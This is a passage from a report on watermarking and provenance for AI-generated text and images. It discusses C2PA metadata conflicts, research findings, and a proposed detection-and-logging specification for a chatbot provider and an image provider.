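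Providers may keep other records to investigate abuse. Krishna and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI stored conversations for at least 30 days for this purpose, even when users had opted out of longer storage. OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports generally describe investigations of activity on the companies' own systems, such as suspicious prompts and connections between accounts. Text watermarks can't have contributed much to reports from before August 2026, because neither company was routinely marking its text. The companies' investigations start with an account and look for the harm it caused, whereas a newspaper with an anonymous report has to start with the report and look for the account that produced it.

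### When metadata and watermark disagree

An image can carry signed metadata and a watermark that contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images, watermarked them and attached valid C2PA manifests that described them only as edited in a photo program. They didn't need to forge a signature, because C2PA doesn't require the signer to disclose that AI made the image. The public Content Credentials checker showed a sample image as human-edited. It warned that it didn't recognise the test certificate, but it didn't check the watermark.

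The researchers then checked both signals together and sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including images they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. However, they used only one robust watermark. A weaker one might disappear, leaving nothing to show that the metadata is misleading.

When a watermark disagrees with another record, the watermark can be wrong about the image as a whole. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes someone who uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph. A checker that reads only the resulting watermark might label the photograph as AI-generated and so discredit a real event. The report recommends showing where the edits are and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original.

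Young and colleagues considered 60 combinations of results from metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, and judged that 20 give high confidence. In all 20, a valid manifest contains a hash that matches the file exactly. The manifest is either attached to the file or retrieved from storage using a watermark. If the watermark is readable but the hashes differ, someone has changed the file. Young and colleagues would generally leave that result to forensic experts.

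That rule is sensible for public accusations but too strict for filtering. Recompressing a picture changes its hash, so many pictures copied from social media would fail the test. A developer can give a picture less weight based on the watermark alone, regardless of its metadata. An investigator should ask the signer for the original file and its editing history.

### A specification for a hosted text model

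Suppose a company runs a chatbot with ten million accounts, and its watermark performs like the one in the Gemma test. It could divide the work between one watermark and a short-lived log:

1. All text carries the same zero-bit mark under one secret key. The mark contains no account number, and the company doesn't split it, because a 400-token text has no signal to spare.
2. Developers submit documents in bulk and receive a broad score band for each one. One boundary has a 10% false positive rate, for heavily contaminated corpora, and another has a 1% rate, for corpora that are mostly human. The company measures both rates separately for each language.
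3. An evidential match requires a false positive rate of one in a million. The company checks this rate on several million human texts, and tests each disputed text under unused keys as well. A match supports only the claim that the model helped produce the text.
4. The detector accepts texts of 200 tokens or more. At that length, the detector in the Gemma test found 39% of marked text at a 1% false positive rate, which implies about 78% at the 10% boundary. The company warns that it will miss most evidential matches below about 1,500 tokens, so nobody should treat a negative result as proof of human authorship.
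5. Any developer can buy bulk scanning, but the company blocks customers who submit many slightly different versions of one text. Police, media, researchers and the other expert bodies in the Code get free access to the evidential test. Only a small internal team can search the log, and it gives account details to outsiders only under a court order.
6. The log keeps each output, its time and its account for 90 days. If the company receives a credible complaint, it preserves the matching entries until the case ends. It tells users about the log and gives them the controls that the Code requires.
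7. An accused person receives the tested text, the score, the threshold, the measured false positive rate and any log entry from their own account. They can ask an independent expert to repeat the test and can submit drafts. The access contract forbids institutions from punishing anyone on the strength of the watermark alone.

The 90-day storage period is a judgement, since keeping records longer would help with slow investigations but expose more private conversations. Score bands give developers most of the benefit of weighting documents without revealing the exact scores, which would help forgers.

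The false report about the clinic began as a harmless 400-token article from this chatbot, and someone then added a sentence about hidden deaths. If a crawler collects the report, the filter, set at the 10% boundary, has about a 90% chance of flagging it. The newspaper's evidential test has only about a 1.4% chance of finding a match, so the newspaper will probably learn nothing from the watermark.

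If a court orders a log search within 90 days, and the user hasn't turned logging off, the company can find the original article and the account that requested it. The company can also see from the log that the false sentence wasn't in the model's answer. The account holder may have added it, or may have published the harmless article for somebody else to alter. After 90 days, the company has only the watermark, which is too weak to settle the matter.

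If another model had paraphrased the article, the watermark would probably be gone, but a similarity search might still find the original. The company could use that match to decide which records to preserve, but shouldn't name the account holder on that evidence alone.

### What changes for an image model

An image provider can use signed metadata and a watermark that carries much more information than a text watermark. The watermark can carry a new random record number for each picture instead of an account number, and the provider can keep the list that connects records to accounts. Someone who reads the watermarks in two pictures then can't tell whether they came from the same user. A text watermark rarely has room for this, because a service that produces billions of answers would need a long number for each one.

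One detection threshold may be enough for both filtering and attribution. Nemecek, He and colleagues tested a 256-bit watermark. The decoder got about half of the bits right on unmarked images and at least 90% right on every marked image, even after compression or a simulated screenshot. They set the threshold at 75%, which an image with random bits would reach less than once in a trillion tries. Real images may not behave like random bits, so the provider still has to test the false-positive rate on millions of photographs. If the rate is that low for real images too, a developer gains almost nothing by accepting more false positives.

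The provider can give the public a free checker that reads the metadata and reports whether the watermark is present. Young and colleagues advise using several watermarks or separate keys before making a detector public, so the provider should put the record number in a separate watermark with a secret key. Images have enough room for both watermarks, but the provider should add the one with the record number last and test both together after ordinary resizing and compression.

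Instead of full copies of the pictures, the provider can store fingerprints, which are short codes that stay nearly the same after small edits to a picture. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) notes that this reduces the privacy problem. Different pictures can occasionally produce matching codes, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review each match, and they don't consider fingerprints suitable for automatic, high-confidence results. The reviewer needs at least a thumbnail for comparison, which brings back some of the storage and privacy problems.

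Appeals also need different evidence. A photographer accused of faking a picture can supply the camera's original file, and the provider can show which part its tool edited if the metadata recorded it. The provider should also disclose whether other image generators inherit its mark. A readable record number that matches a stored fingerprint is much better evidence than the mark alone, because a model that inherited the mark is unlikely to reproduce both the number and its matching picture.
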